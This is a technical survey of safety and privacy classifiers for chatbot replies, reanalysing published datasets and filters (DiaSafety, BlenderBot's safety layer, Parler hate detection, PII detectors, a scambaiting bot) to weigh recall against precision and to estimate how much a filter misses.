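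Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, studied the hard cases with DiaSafety, a dataset in which every unsafe reply is harmless when read alone. It has 11,492 message-reply pairs, 45% of them unsafe, drawn from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots. The table gives their classifier's F1 score, in percent, for each kind of unsafe reply, with and without the user's message.

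| Category | Pairs | Agreement or accuracy of labels | F1 with message | F1 from reply alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user, for instance by sarcasm | 1,521 | kappa 0.50 | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Ignoring a risk to the user's health, such as suicide | 1,940 | kappa 0.24 | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Giving medical advice without being qualified | 2,611 | 92% accurate | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Agreeing with a toxic message | 3,210 | 93% accurate | 94.5 | 80.9 |
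| Expressing a biased opinion | 2,210 | kappa 0.36 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

Sun and colleagues collected no data for a sixth category, giving opinions on sensitive topics, because they thought people disagree too much about what is sensitive.

In the categories with a kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, three workers judged each pair and the majority decided. The workers first saw the reply alone, and the team kept only replies that the workers judged harmless. For medical advice and toxic agreement, classifiers supplied the labels and people checked a sample of 200. These two categories also have the highest F1 scores, perhaps partly because a classifier can learn another classifier's labels more easily than human judgements.

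Adding the user's message as context raised F1, averaged over the safe class and the five unsafe ones, from 70.6% to 84.0%. This comparison isolates the effect of context better than ToxiChat's because the type of model stayed the same.

Sun and colleagues also tested four existing tools. Detoxify and Google's Perspective API score single comments for toxicity, while the other two take conversations as input. One of these comes from a 2019 project in which people tried to fool a classifier, and the other from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published recall on safe replies.

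| Classifier | Text it read | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Reply | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Perspective API | Reply | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Detoxify | Message and reply | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Perspective API | Message and reply | 62.3% | 45.1% |
| 2019 project | Message and reply | 55.9% | 37.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Message and reply | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Detoxify, fine-tuned on DiaSafety | Message and reply | 82.4% | 22.1% |
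| Sun and colleagues | Message and reply | 85.8% | 14.1% |

The two toxicity tools missed about 94% of unsafe replies when given only the reply. Detoxify missed so many partly because the team had already used it to remove openly toxic replies from the dataset. Adding the user's message before the reply raised recall but also the false-positive rate. A tool that looks for toxic words flags the pair when the user's message contains them, even if the reply is a polite objection.

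The classifier trained on DiaSafety is far better, but its training and test pairs come from the same collection. Even with the recall and false-positive rate in the table, its precision would be only about 11% if 2% of replies were unsafe.

Sun and colleagues recommend checking each reply with Detoxify first, then running the context classifier on the replies that pass, together with the user's message. They argue that earlier training on toxic comments made the fine-tuned Detoxify worse at judging context. If so, starting from HateBERT could cause the same problem. However, their evidence is weakened by the comparison of a single Detoxify model with a set of five classifiers, one per category, which may explain part of the performance gap.

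### Inappropriate without being toxic

Some replies are polite in any context but still unacceptable. Alexander Panchenko of Skoltech, a Moscow research university, gives an example in the university's *Neural model seeks ‘inappropriateness’ to reduce chatbot awkwardness*: a chatbot that helpfully discusses the "best ways" to commit suicide. His group set out to detect such messages in Russian. *Detecting Inappropriate Messages on Sensitive Topics that Could Harm a Company’s Reputation* (Babakov, Logacheva and colleagues, 2021) defines an inappropriate message as one on a sensitive topic that can frustrate the reader or harm the speaker's reputation.

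The group labelled its data in two stages. In the first, crowd workers marked which of 18 sensitive topics, such as drugs, religion or weapons, each text touched on. The list came from the legal and public-relations departments of a large telecommunications company. Since 18 topics were too many to consider at once, each text went through three tasks with six topics each. The group added texts it found by keyword and checked by hand, and trained a topic classifier on the result.

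The team then used the topic classifier to help select texts for the second stage. A third were clearly on a sensitive topic, a third were possibly on one, and a third were random. The team removed openly toxic texts, which existing tools could catch. They had tried to write explicit rules for each topic but gave up. Instead, workers imagined that a company's chatbot had produced each remaining sentence and answered yes or no to whether it could harm the company's reputation. A filter that bans the topic of gambling would remove both an advertisement for a betting site, which counts as inappropriate, and a remark that the law blocks a bookmaker's website, which does not.

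This produced 82,063 labelled texts. The team dropped those on which workers' answers were too uncertain, leaving 74,376. A Russian BERT classifier reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.84 on a held-out part of these. It would probably do worse as an output filter, because it would have to classify the difficult replies too.

This kind of selection strongly affected alpha in a larger version of the dataset, described in *Beyond Plain Toxic* (Babakov, Logacheva and Panchenko, 2022). The full set of 163,332 labelled texts had an alpha of 0.39. Removing 24% of the texts, mainly ones on which workers disagreed, raised it to 0.65. Keeping only unanimous texts would have made alpha 1 by definition and still left more than 97,000 texts. The higher alpha is therefore weak evidence that people share an idea of what is inappropriate.

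Their improved classifier had a precision, recall and F1 of 0.87, but these seem to be averages over appropriate and inappropriate texts. One of their weak baselines scored 0.53, 0.73 and 0.62. A filter that flags nothing would get the same averages if 73% of the texts were appropriate. The improved classifier's recall on inappropriate texts alone could therefore be well below 0.87.

The texts are also forum sentences without the surrounding conversation. Babakov and colleagues mention earlier studies in which context did not significantly affect toxicity detection. That may hold for ordinary comments, where most abuse is visible in the wording, but not for the replies in DiaSafety.

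All three datasets are now outdated because their texts come from forum users or long-obsolete chatbots. Newer collections label the answers of instruction-following models. BeaverTails (2023) has more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, which people labelled for 14 kinds of harm. WildGuardMix (2024) has about 92,000 prompts, some with replies, and labels harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals separately.

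### How the labelling rule limits recall

Before any training starts, the developer decides how many annotators must object before a reply counts as inappropriate. Suppose three annotators judge each reply independently. Each catches an inappropriate reply with probability 0.8 and wrongly flags an acceptable one with probability 0.05. If the majority decides, the chance of catching an inappropriate reply is

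0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896.

If one objection is enough to flag a reply, the chance of flagging an inappropriate reply is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The chance of wrongly flagging an acceptable one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, compared with 0.7% under the majority rule. The table applies these rules to the 10,000 replies from the earlier example, 200 of which are inappropriate, and adds ToxiChat's rule of two votes out of five.

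| Rule | Inappropriate replies caught | Acceptable replies flagged | Replies labelled inappropriate | Of these, correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80% | 5% | 650 | 25% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 250 | 72% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 1,596 | 12% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 2.3% | 420 | 47% |

Majority voting labels about 21 of the 200 inappropriate replies as acceptable. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would also miss these replies, but its measured recall would be 100% because the test labels contain the same errors. Training on many replies can average out some of the annotators' random mistakes, but not the ones they make regularly, such as missing sarcasm.

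Labelling a reply inappropriate on one vote out of three catches 19 more inappropriate replies than the majority rule, but wrongly labels about 1,327 more acceptable ones. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 69 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring two votes out of five catches as many inappropriate replies as one out of three, with far fewer mistakes, but needs two more judgements per reply. It beats the majority of three once a miss is about 8 times as bad as a false alarm.

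These figures assume that annotators make mistakes independently, but real annotators don't, because some replies are obvious to everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose every annotator catches the same three quarters of the inappropriate replies, and each independently catches any given reply among the rest with probability 0.2. Each annotator still catches 80% overall, but "any one of three" catches 87% instead of 99%, and the majority catches 78%, less than a single annotator.

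People with similar backgrounds also tend to overlook the same things. Babakov and colleagues cite research in which crowd workers considered misogyny less toxic than other kinds of abuse. More votes from the same pool of workers would only confirm that judgement. The Russian project gave more weight to the votes of workers who often agreed with the others. This reduces the influence of careless workers, but it can also discount the few who recognise an insult that the rest miss.

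Annotators can disagree without any of them being mistaken. If 40% of careful readers find a reply offensive and 60% don't, a majority label of "acceptable" hides that many users would object. Xu and colleagues asked workers to estimate what share of the population would consider a reply unsafe, with bands for under 10%, under half and over half. Other datasets record the share of annotators who object. How many objections are too many is a policy question that labelling can't answer, but keeping these shares lets the operator decide it later.

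### Putting a safety classifier around a chatbot

Xu and colleagues at Facebook also measured what happens when a classifier controls a chatbot. They used BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and had the classifier check both the user's message and the bot's reply. If it flagged either one, the software replaced the reply with a standard text. One version of this text was an apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", and the other proposed a new subject, chosen at random from 1,087 harmless topics.

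To train a better classifier, the team paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive and to label the results, which produced 5,784 conversations. A classifier trained on these and older data had an F1 of 80.8% on unsafe texts from such conversations, compared with 61% for a similar classifier trained without them. Training on single turns, without the earlier conversation, gave an F1 of 78.3%, so most of the gain came from suitable examples and only a little from the earlier conversation.

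The team then tested the complete system, which changes the subject after each flag, on 180 conversations designed to provoke unsafe replies. To measure engagement, the team asked people to compare ordinary conversations held with the filtered bot and the unfiltered bot, and to choose which bot they would prefer for a long conversation.

| Classifier around BlenderBot | Acceptable replies when provoked | Subject changes in ordinary chat | People who preferred the filtered bot |
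|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Trained on older data | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Trained on provoked conversations as well | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| The same, plus a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier alone | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |

The classifier trained on provoked conversations cut the number of unacceptable replies from 81 to 10. In ordinary chat it triggered a change of subject in only 0.3% of replies, so its false alarm rate there was at most 0.3%. But the same classifier caught only 58% of the unsafe replies in DiaSafety, where offensive wording is little help in identifying them.

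Only the 37% preference for the topic classifier alone differs significantly from an even split in the table. That is reassuring for the other filters, but people who saw a subject change in three replies out of a thousand had little reason to be annoyed. An operator can't infer from this test how users would react to a recall-first filter that interrupts them often.

The team tested the canned apology only in a bot trained to give it without relying on a separate classifier. People preferred that bot to the original 40% of the time, a statistically significant loss. They preferred a bot trained to change the subject 46% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The wording may not be the only reason people liked the apologizing bot less, because it also used its standard text more often in a set of ordinary dialogues (1.2% of replies, against 0.2% for the subject-changing bot).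 Building safety into the bot also worked less well than filtering. The subject-changing bot gave acceptable replies in 75.6% of the provoked conversations, compared with 87.2% for a separate filter using the same classifier.

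## Choosing recall or precision: a Parler hate filter, reply filters and a Reddit experiment

After settling on labels, a developer must decide whether it is worse to miss harmful text or to flag harmless text. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), a guide to testing chatbots, bases that decision on the classifier's purpose. To keep its own chatbot from writing something inappropriate, a team may choose the tool with the highest recall or use several tools together. It may put precision first when identifying abusive users, because a false alarm accuses an innocent person.

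The guide compares three tools on 500 utterances from the provoked conversations that Xu and colleagues collected. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | Unsafe utterances flagged (of 217) | Safe utterances flagged (of 283) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 15 | 1 | 94% | 7% |
| Perspective API | 75 | 16 | 82% | 35% |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 107 | 45 | 70% | 49% |

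The safety classifier catches 32 more unsafe utterances than Perspective but raises 29 more false alarms. With only 2% of utterances unsafe, it would be the better choice only if a miss were at least about 34 times as bad as a false alarm. It has the highest recall of the three tools but still misses half of the 217 unsafe utterances. Flagging every utterance that at least one tool flags would catch between 107 and 197 of them, depending on how much the tools overlap. The overlap may be small, since all three rarely flagged the same chatbot reply in the guide's other tests.

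Some of the safety classifier's false alarms probably come from its broad training labels. Annotators marked messages that would not be OK to send to a new acquaintance online. The classifier flagged a bot, for example, for saying it preferred whiskey to wine.

### A Parler filter with a second stage

Schneider, Ghantous and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT*, studied which groups hateful posts attack on Parler, a social network that advertises itself as a home of free speech. They used two BERT classifiers in sequence. The first identifies hateful posts, and the second labels the target of each one as Jews, Muslims, Black people, LGBT people or "other".

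The first classifier was trained on 10,121 Parler posts, each with an average hatefulness rating from 1 to 5. If an average of 3 or higher counts as hateful, 31.85% of the posts are hateful. The team found many posts just above 3 doubtful, so they also tried a cut-off of 4. This cut-off defines which posts count as hateful and is separate from the threshold on a filter's score, which sets how readily the filter flags text.

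The team trained on 80% of the posts and tested on the rest. They went through the training posts ten times in batches of 8, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and cross-entropy loss. In some versions, they gave the rarer, hateful class more weight in the loss. In some, they also added copies of posts machine-translated into another language and back, to vary the wording. All results are in percent.

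| Label cut-off | Weighted loss | Translated copies | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no | 74 | 49 | 62 | 55 |
| 3 | yes | no | 75 | 76 | 59 | 66 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 76 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| 4 | no | no | 89 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| 4 | yes | no | 80 | 63 | 30 | 41 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 87 | 34 | 42 | 37 |

Schneider and colleagues chose the model in the second row. They write that they want "the lowest recall", but they must mean the highest, because they ask for as few false negatives as possible and picked the model with the best recall. That model's recall and F1 imply a precision of 58%, which matches the table's 59% apart from rounding.

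The highest accuracy in the table, 89%, means little. The published figures imply that only about a tenth of the posts are hateful at a cut-off of 4, so a filter that flagged nothing would be about 90% accurate.

The test set contains about 2,024 posts, 645 of them hateful under the cut-off of 3. Weighting increases the number of hateful posts the model catches from about 316 to 490, and the number of false alarms from 194 to 340. The weighted model is better on these posts if a miss is at least 0.84 times as bad as a false alarm, which most people would accept even without a second stage. On a network where 2% of posts were hateful, a miss would have to be about 19 times as bad as a false alarm for the weighted model to be better.

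The team accepted the extra false alarms because the second classifier can label them "other". That classifier is also meant to set aside attacks on politicians, which the annotators often rated as hateful although the study defines hate speech as hate against minorities.

The argument is sound in principle, because a later stage can discard a false alarm but cannot recover a post that the first stage missed. If the two stages make independent errors, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Filter A from the earlier example catches 190 of 200 inappropriate replies and raises 980 false alarms. If a second stage keeps 90% of those inappropriate replies and 10% of the false alarms, the pair catches 171 inappropriate replies and raises 98 false alarms. Filter B alone also raises 98 false alarms but catches only 140 inappropriate replies.

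It is unclear whether the Parler filter's second stage works this well. Schneider and colleagues tested it on 276 Parler posts, all with the top hatefulness rating of 5, so the test contained few, if any, of the harmless posts that the stage is supposed to discard. The most accurate version classified 82% of the posts correctly. The second stage can also miss hateful posts. In one of the team's examples, an insult aimed at Muslims didn't name them, and the second stage labeled it "other". It is also doubtful that the two stages make independent errors, since both are BERT models and may well misclassify the same harmless posts.

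### HateBERT and other classifiers for replies

Little published work uses HateBERT as a recall-first filter for chatbot replies. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), which studies safety training for chatbots that write Singlish, the English of Singapore, comes fairly close. It scores replies with a HateBERT classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, but it uses the scores only to measure how safe the chatbot is, not to filter its replies.

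At its default threshold, a HateBERT classifier can miss most of the text that a recall-first filter should catch. The software company ZenML, summarising research by the writing-tool company Grammarly, reports that HateBERT fine-tuned on HatEval had 95.2% precision and 6.0% recall on "delicate" text. Grammarly's own model, a RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned for the task, had 81.4% precision and 78.3% recall. Much of the difference probably comes from HatEval's narrow definition of hate. Lowering HateBERT's threshold would help only if the model scores the delicate texts it missed higher than harmless ones.

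*Democratizing Chatbot Debugging* (2023) compares two classifiers trained on labelled chatbot replies. One is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the other is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and needs much less computation. Overall accuracy is almost equal, at 90.6% for RoBERTa and 91.0% for the random forest. On inappropriate replies, RoBERTa has a precision of .810 and a recall of .781, against .789 and .819 for the random forest. For every 100 inappropriate replies, the random forest catches about four more and raises about four more false alarms. A developer who worries more about misses than false alarms would choose the random forest.

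### When a flag costs little

False alarms matter least when the software can generate another reply. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) ran each assistant reply through OpenAI's moderation classifier before a participant saw it. If the classifier flagged a reply, the software generated new ones until one passed. With Filter A, which flags 11.7% of replies, this would take an average of 1.13 drafts per answer.

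Retrying has a less obvious risk, because every new draft is another chance for an inappropriate reply to pass the filter. Suppose a user's provocation makes 90% of the drafts inappropriate. Filter A passes 5% of those and 90% of the acceptable ones, so 4.5% of all drafts are inappropriate and pass, while 9% are acceptable and pass. If the software retries until something passes, a third of the answers that users see are inappropriate, despite a recall of 95%. If it stopped after the first flag, the figure would be 4.5%. An operator should therefore limit the retries and then send a standard refusal. The study's participants reported no replies, but a few inappropriate ones that the filter missed could easily have gone unreported.

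*SQuARe* (2023), a Korean project on sensitive questions, generates several replies and shows the one that a classifier rates most acceptable, without applying a threshold. The user always gets an answer, but it will be a bad one if every draft is bad. When the classifier uses its usual cut-off instead, it recognises 79.7% of unacceptable replies in one test set and 87.5% in another.

False alarms also do little harm when a team is cleaning data. To find prompt templates that reliably produced harmless replies to harmless requests, *Safe at the Margins* scored the replies with LionGuard, a classifier for Singaporean English, at its "high recall" threshold. It dropped any template for which fewer than 80% of the replies passed, which removed ten templates from the safe set. Dropping a good template by mistake only makes the set slightly less varied.

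### When a person reads the rejected drafts

*Automating App Review Response Generation Based on Contextual Knowledge* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that drafts developers' replies to app reviews. A filter flags drafts that are likely to be inaccurate, rather than abusive, so that developers can check them before posting. It makes this prediction using only the words of the user's review, not the draft itself.

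The team's own counts show that the reported precision of 83.0% and recall of 93.6% are for detecting good drafts, although the team reports them for bad drafts. The figures therefore don't show that this is an excellent recall-first filter.

| | Good drafts | Bad drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter passes the draft | 73 | 15 |
| Filter sends it to a developer | 5 | 7 |

For bad drafts, precision is 58% (7/12) and recall is 32% (7/22). By the published measure, a filter that passed every draft would have 78% precision and 100% recall.

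Gao and colleagues suggest that developers can post the remaining drafts directly. By these counts, 17% of those drafts would be bad. On a larger test set, the filter removed 2,106 of 14,727 drafts (14.3%), and the average similarity between the remaining drafts and the developers' real replies rose only from 40.34 to 40.55 on a scale of 100.

Dismissing a false alarm takes a developer only the time to read a draft, so this filter could flag far more. Reading the other 88 drafts would reveal 15 more bad ones, about one in six. Developers who would rather read six drafts than post one bad reply should read them all until they have a better filter.

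### When a flag accuses someone

Precision matters more when a flag leads software to contact a person. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with a chatbot would make Reddit users less toxic. They invited a user only if a human moderator or moderation software had removed one of the user's comments and Perspective also gave that comment a high toxicity score. The threshold was .7 if a human had removed the comment and .85 if software had. The team required both signals so that it would be less likely to contact someone because of a classifier's false positive. The higher threshold for automatic removals makes sense because two pieces of software are more likely to make the same mistake than a moderator and a classifier are.

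Requiring both signals lowered recall, since the researchers never contacted toxic users whose comments the moderators overlooked. That did little harm because the researchers needed only a sample of toxic users. The missed users also seem to have lost little, since among the 893 participants, those assigned to a chatbot showed no significant change in behaviour over the following month compared with a control group.

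False alarms could do more damage. Many participants complained that the bot lacked the context to see why their comment was not toxic. Some were surely making excuses, but a moderator and a toxicity score can both be wrong about a joke between friends. The bot's opening questions may matter too. In the first round, it asked people why they had written the removed comment, and 29% of the conversations contained hostility. In the second, it began with broader questions about online behaviour, and 11% did. The team also made other changes between the rounds, and the share of people who accepted the invitation fell from about 20% to 9%, so the drop in hostility cannot be attributed to the wording alone.

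Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, had even more reason to avoid false alarms, because their bot replied publicly to Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. A false alarm would make it rebuke someone who had written nothing hateful. The team aimed for maximum precision. In testing, one of their two classifiers had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.64, while the other had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.70.

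They still had a person approve every reply before posting. The approvers rejected 406 of 1,282 generated replies, 238 of them because the classifier had wrongly flagged the original tweet. So at least 19% of the flags behind these replies were wrong, even though the classifier had perfect precision in testing.

The lower base rate of hate in the experiment explains much of the fall in precision. During the experiment, the classifier flagged 3,143 of 61,507 tweets. If 19% of those flags were wrong and recall was still 0.64, the false-positive rate was only about 1%. In the team's labelled data, where a third of the tweets were hateful, the same rate would give a precision of 97%, and a small test set could easily produce no false positives. The approvers also rejected 168 replies for other reasons, such as invented facts or straying off topic, which a hate classifier cannot detect.

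### When to put recall first

Human review makes a recall-first filter much more attractive, but somebody has to do the reading. *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech across a day of tweets, gives a formula for the load:

share of texts to review = recall · base rate / precision.

In the running example, this is 11.7% for Filter A and 2.4% for Filter B. A chatbot that writes a million replies a day would send reviewers about 117,000 of them with Filter A. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take 650 hours a day, and users would have to wait for their answers.

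If reviewers can handle the load, review can change which filter is better. Suppose reading a reply is a twentieth as bad as wrongly blocking one, and reviewers uphold a tenth of the false alarms and wrongly release a tenth of the inappropriate replies. Filter A sends them 932 more replies than Filter B, and reading those is as bad as wrongly blocking 47. After review, 88 more acceptable replies and 45 more inappropriate ones stay blocked. Filter A is then better if missing an inappropriate reply is at least about three times as bad as wrongly blocking an acceptable one. Without review, a miss had to be 17.6 times as bad.

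Recall should therefore come first when a miss does serious harm and a flag leads to a step that takes little effort and can be undone, such as another draft or a second review. The second reviewer, whether a person or a model, must be good at recognising the texts that the first filter gets wrong, and the developer has to test the reviewer on those texts. The reviewer must also be able to keep up with the number of flagged texts, since hurried reviewers may start approving whatever they see.

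Precision should come first when the flag is the final decision, when it amounts to an accusation, or when a false alarm silences a speaker. It should also come first when a miss does little harm, as in an experiment that needs only some of the toxic users. Precision falls as abuse becomes rarer, so a developer who plans to act against users needs to know the filter's precision on real traffic. Google advises developers to adjust the threshold until the filter is safe enough without over-filtering, but they can find that point only if they know how much the filter misses.

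### Estimating recall from samples

Precision is fairly easy to check because the flagged texts are few and already in one place. Missed texts are scattered among everything the filter passed, and a quick look at the passed texts can be very misleading.

In *A Dataset and Baselines for Multilingual Reply Suggestion*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a collection of Reddit messages and replies for training software that suggests quick replies. They removed a pair if their own toxicity classifier scored it above 0.9 or, in some of the English data, if Perspective scored it above 0.5. This removed about 1% of the pairs. They then read 300 random remaining pairs, found nothing toxic, and concluded that the filter had high recall.

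The conclusion doesn't follow. If a share q of the remaining pairs is toxic, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is just under 1%, so with 95% confidence the sample rules out only shares above about 1%. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) But the filter had removed only about 1% of the pairs. Even if all of those were toxic, nearly 1% of the rest could be too, and the filter would then have caught only about half of the toxic pairs.

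The table shows how little the sample can distinguish, assuming that every removed pair was toxic.

| True recall | Toxic share of the remaining pairs | Chance of finding none in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 67% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 80% | 0.25% | 47% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 85% |

A filter that missed a fifth of the toxic pairs would pass this check almost half the time. If only half of the removed pairs were toxic, even a recall of 34% would be compatible with the result. To show a recall of at least 95% with the same confidence, Zhang and colleagues would have had to read about 5,600 pairs without finding a toxic one. The sample does show that the remaining data are fairly clean, which may be enough for a training set.

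A better estimate starts with labelled samples of both the flagged and the passed texts. Filter B, for example, flags 238 of 10,000 replies. The operator labels all 238 and finds 140 inappropriate ones, then labels 1,000 random replies from the 9,762 that passed and finds six. Scaled up to all the passed replies, that is about 59 misses, which gives an estimated recall of 70%. But a count of six is compatible with an expected count from about 2.2 to 13.1, so the 95% interval for recall runs from 52% to 87%, a range that reporting only the 70% would hide.

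Choosing the sample by score can narrow the interval. Most misses usually score just below the threshold, so the operator should label a larger share of those replies. Suppose 762 of the passed replies are near the threshold and contain 45 of the 60 misses, while the other 9,000 contain 15. Labelling 328 of the first group and 672 of the second cuts the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 23 to about 16. A purely random sample would have to be about twice as large to match that. The operator must then weight each miss found by the number of replies it represents, which is 2.3 in the first group and 13.4 in the second.

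Doing nearly all the labelling near the threshold would be a mistake. If the operator labelled all 762 of those replies and only 238 of the others, the standard error would return to about 23. Low-scoring replies matter because the filter passes so many of them and because they include its most confident misses, such as polite agreement with a hateful message.

Annotators make mistakes here too. If they overlook a fifth of the inappropriate replies in a long run of harmless ones, the 300 clean pairs rule out only toxic shares above 1.2%. Mixing flagged and passed texts and hiding the filter's decision at least keeps annotators from assuming that a passed text is fine.

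Random samples also reveal little about what kind of text a filter misses, because they contain so few misses. *Clio* (2024) describes a system from Anthropic that sorts chatbot conversations into groups by topic. Its developers looked for groups that seemed worrying but that their safety classifiers rarely flagged. They found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the other 69% may have been acceptable, so recall can't be calculated from these figures, but the developers can use them to decide where to collect more examples for labelling.

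## Screening replies for private information: chatbots that answer scammers

An abuse classifier would pass a polite reply such as "She lives at 14 Mill Lane, above the bakery". A detector that sees only the reply cannot tell whether it is going to a courier who needs the address, which is harmless, or to a violent former partner, which is dangerous. *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts private information in a different category from abuse and describes its risks as little studied.

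Most detectors have the narrower task of finding personal details and labeling their type. Developers disagree about which details to flag. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that flags a phone number only if it belongs to a private person. The detector in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) also flags company numbers and leaves the selection of relevant ones to later software.

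### Patterns, names and context

The simplest method is pattern matching, which searches for strings in a certain format, such as 12 to 19 digits for a payment card. It is fast and works well for email addresses, but it can also flag harmless strings. Hsu and Berlin give the example of an order number that looks exactly like a card number. Pattern matching also misses private details that have no fixed format, such as an illness.

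Named-entity recognition uses a model trained to mark the names of people, organisations and places. It finds names that no pattern could describe, but it may flag a historical figure such as Napoleon as readily as a patient, and it misses types of detail it was not trained on. In *PIIBench* (2026), a BERT model of this kind had a precision of 8% and a recall of 6% on personal details, with a detection counted only if its type and exact boundaries were right.

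Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines patterns with named-entity recognition. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio had high recall on maths tutoring conversations but redacted many ordinary numbers. Language models prompted with the mathematical context had similar recall and up to 90% fewer false alarms.

Learned classifiers such as Privacy Filter are trained on labelled personal details and use the surrounding words. Privacy Filter scores every token for eight types of detail, and the operator can adjust it to favour recall or precision. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it can miss uncommon names and new password formats, and can wrongly flag public places and sample passwords. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured Privacy Filter's precision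 at 62% and its recall at 63% on 100 synthetic texts. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and non-English addresses caused the most misses.

A large language model can also detect private information when prompted. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 machine-written records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as religion and dates of birth, while the entity recogniser GLiNER found 42%, Privacy Filter 57%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial details, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, while Claude found 84%.

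Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly reported a given type of detail in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measured recall on a synthetic test set. The table gives recall first under labels that GPT-5 Mini assigned from Hsu and Berlin's written definitions, then under the test set's original labels.

| Detail | Hsu and Berlin, new labels | Hsu and Berlin, original labels | NVIDIA's GLiNER, new labels | NVIDIA's GLiNER, original labels |
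|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 97.6% | 95.5% | 68.5% | 57.3% |
| Social security number | 92.3% | 23.7% | 49.4% | 12.6% |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 39.4% | 63.7% | 24.3% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 74.3% |

The detectors' output is the same under both sets of labels. Recall is much lower under the original labels because they include many strings with nothing nearby to show what they are. Hsu and Berlin's detector was trained on labels like the new ones, which gives it an advantage under those labels, but it also beats GLiNER under the original ones. Privacy Filter does better than both detectors on phone numbers, at about 95%.

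A detector with 97.6% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 49% if one conversation in 1,000 contains a card number, and about 9% if one in 10,000 does.

### A chatbot that poses as the victim

*Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects scams in a user's conversations and, with the user's consent, replies in the user's place to waste the scammer's time. The details to protect here are clearly the user's own. The system must not give the scammer the user's real account number, but it can give an invented one without harming the user.

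The first of three thresholds determines when the software warns the user. A model scores each message from the suspected scammer between 0 and 1. The software either adds up these scores or takes a moving average that favours recent messages, then adds a score for the whole conversation. It issues the warning if the total exceeds 0.7. With plain addition, eight messages that score 0.1 each are enough to trigger it.

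Once the chatbot takes over, it writes five drafts for each reply and ranks them by

f = α·log(1 + E) − γ·H²,

where E is how engaging the draft is and H is its harm score, both from 0 to 1. The harm score reflects the risk that a draft reveals personal details or otherwise helps the scammer. In the experiments α was 2 and γ was 1. The privacy threshold rules out any draft with a harm score above 0.4, however engaging it is.

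That cut-off does more than the ranking to block dangerous replies. In two of the paper's examples, a draft offering to resend part of a bank account number has E = 0.9 and H = 0.5, while "Hmm, not sure" has 0.1 for both. The paper's worked example rejects the first draft, but it uses α = 1 and γ = 5. With the weights from the experiments and base-10 logarithms, the first draft scores 0.31 and the second 0.07, so the ranking alone would select the dangerous one.

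The model usually gives bank details a harm score of 0.8 to 1.0 and email addresses 0.7 to 0.8, so the cut-off should stop most of them. Vaguer hints get through, such as a remark that the victim's son lives in New York. Several such hints can together identify someone, and a filter that scores each reply separately cannot detect this. Lee, Park and Son study the problem in *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk*.

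The remaining threshold is used to decide whether to continue. If the scam score falls below this threshold or rises above the starting one, the software asks the user what to do. Both are 0.7, so almost any score would trigger the question. Hossain and colleagues also mention an adaptive harm threshold that ensures at least one draft passes. If it does this by raising the limit when all five drafts fail, it loosens the filter in the cases where the user most needs it.

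### What the leakage score measures

The paper reports personal-information leakage of no more than 0.0085 and engagement of about 0.80. Both figures come from a simulation in which ten devices trained a shared model without exchanging their conversations.

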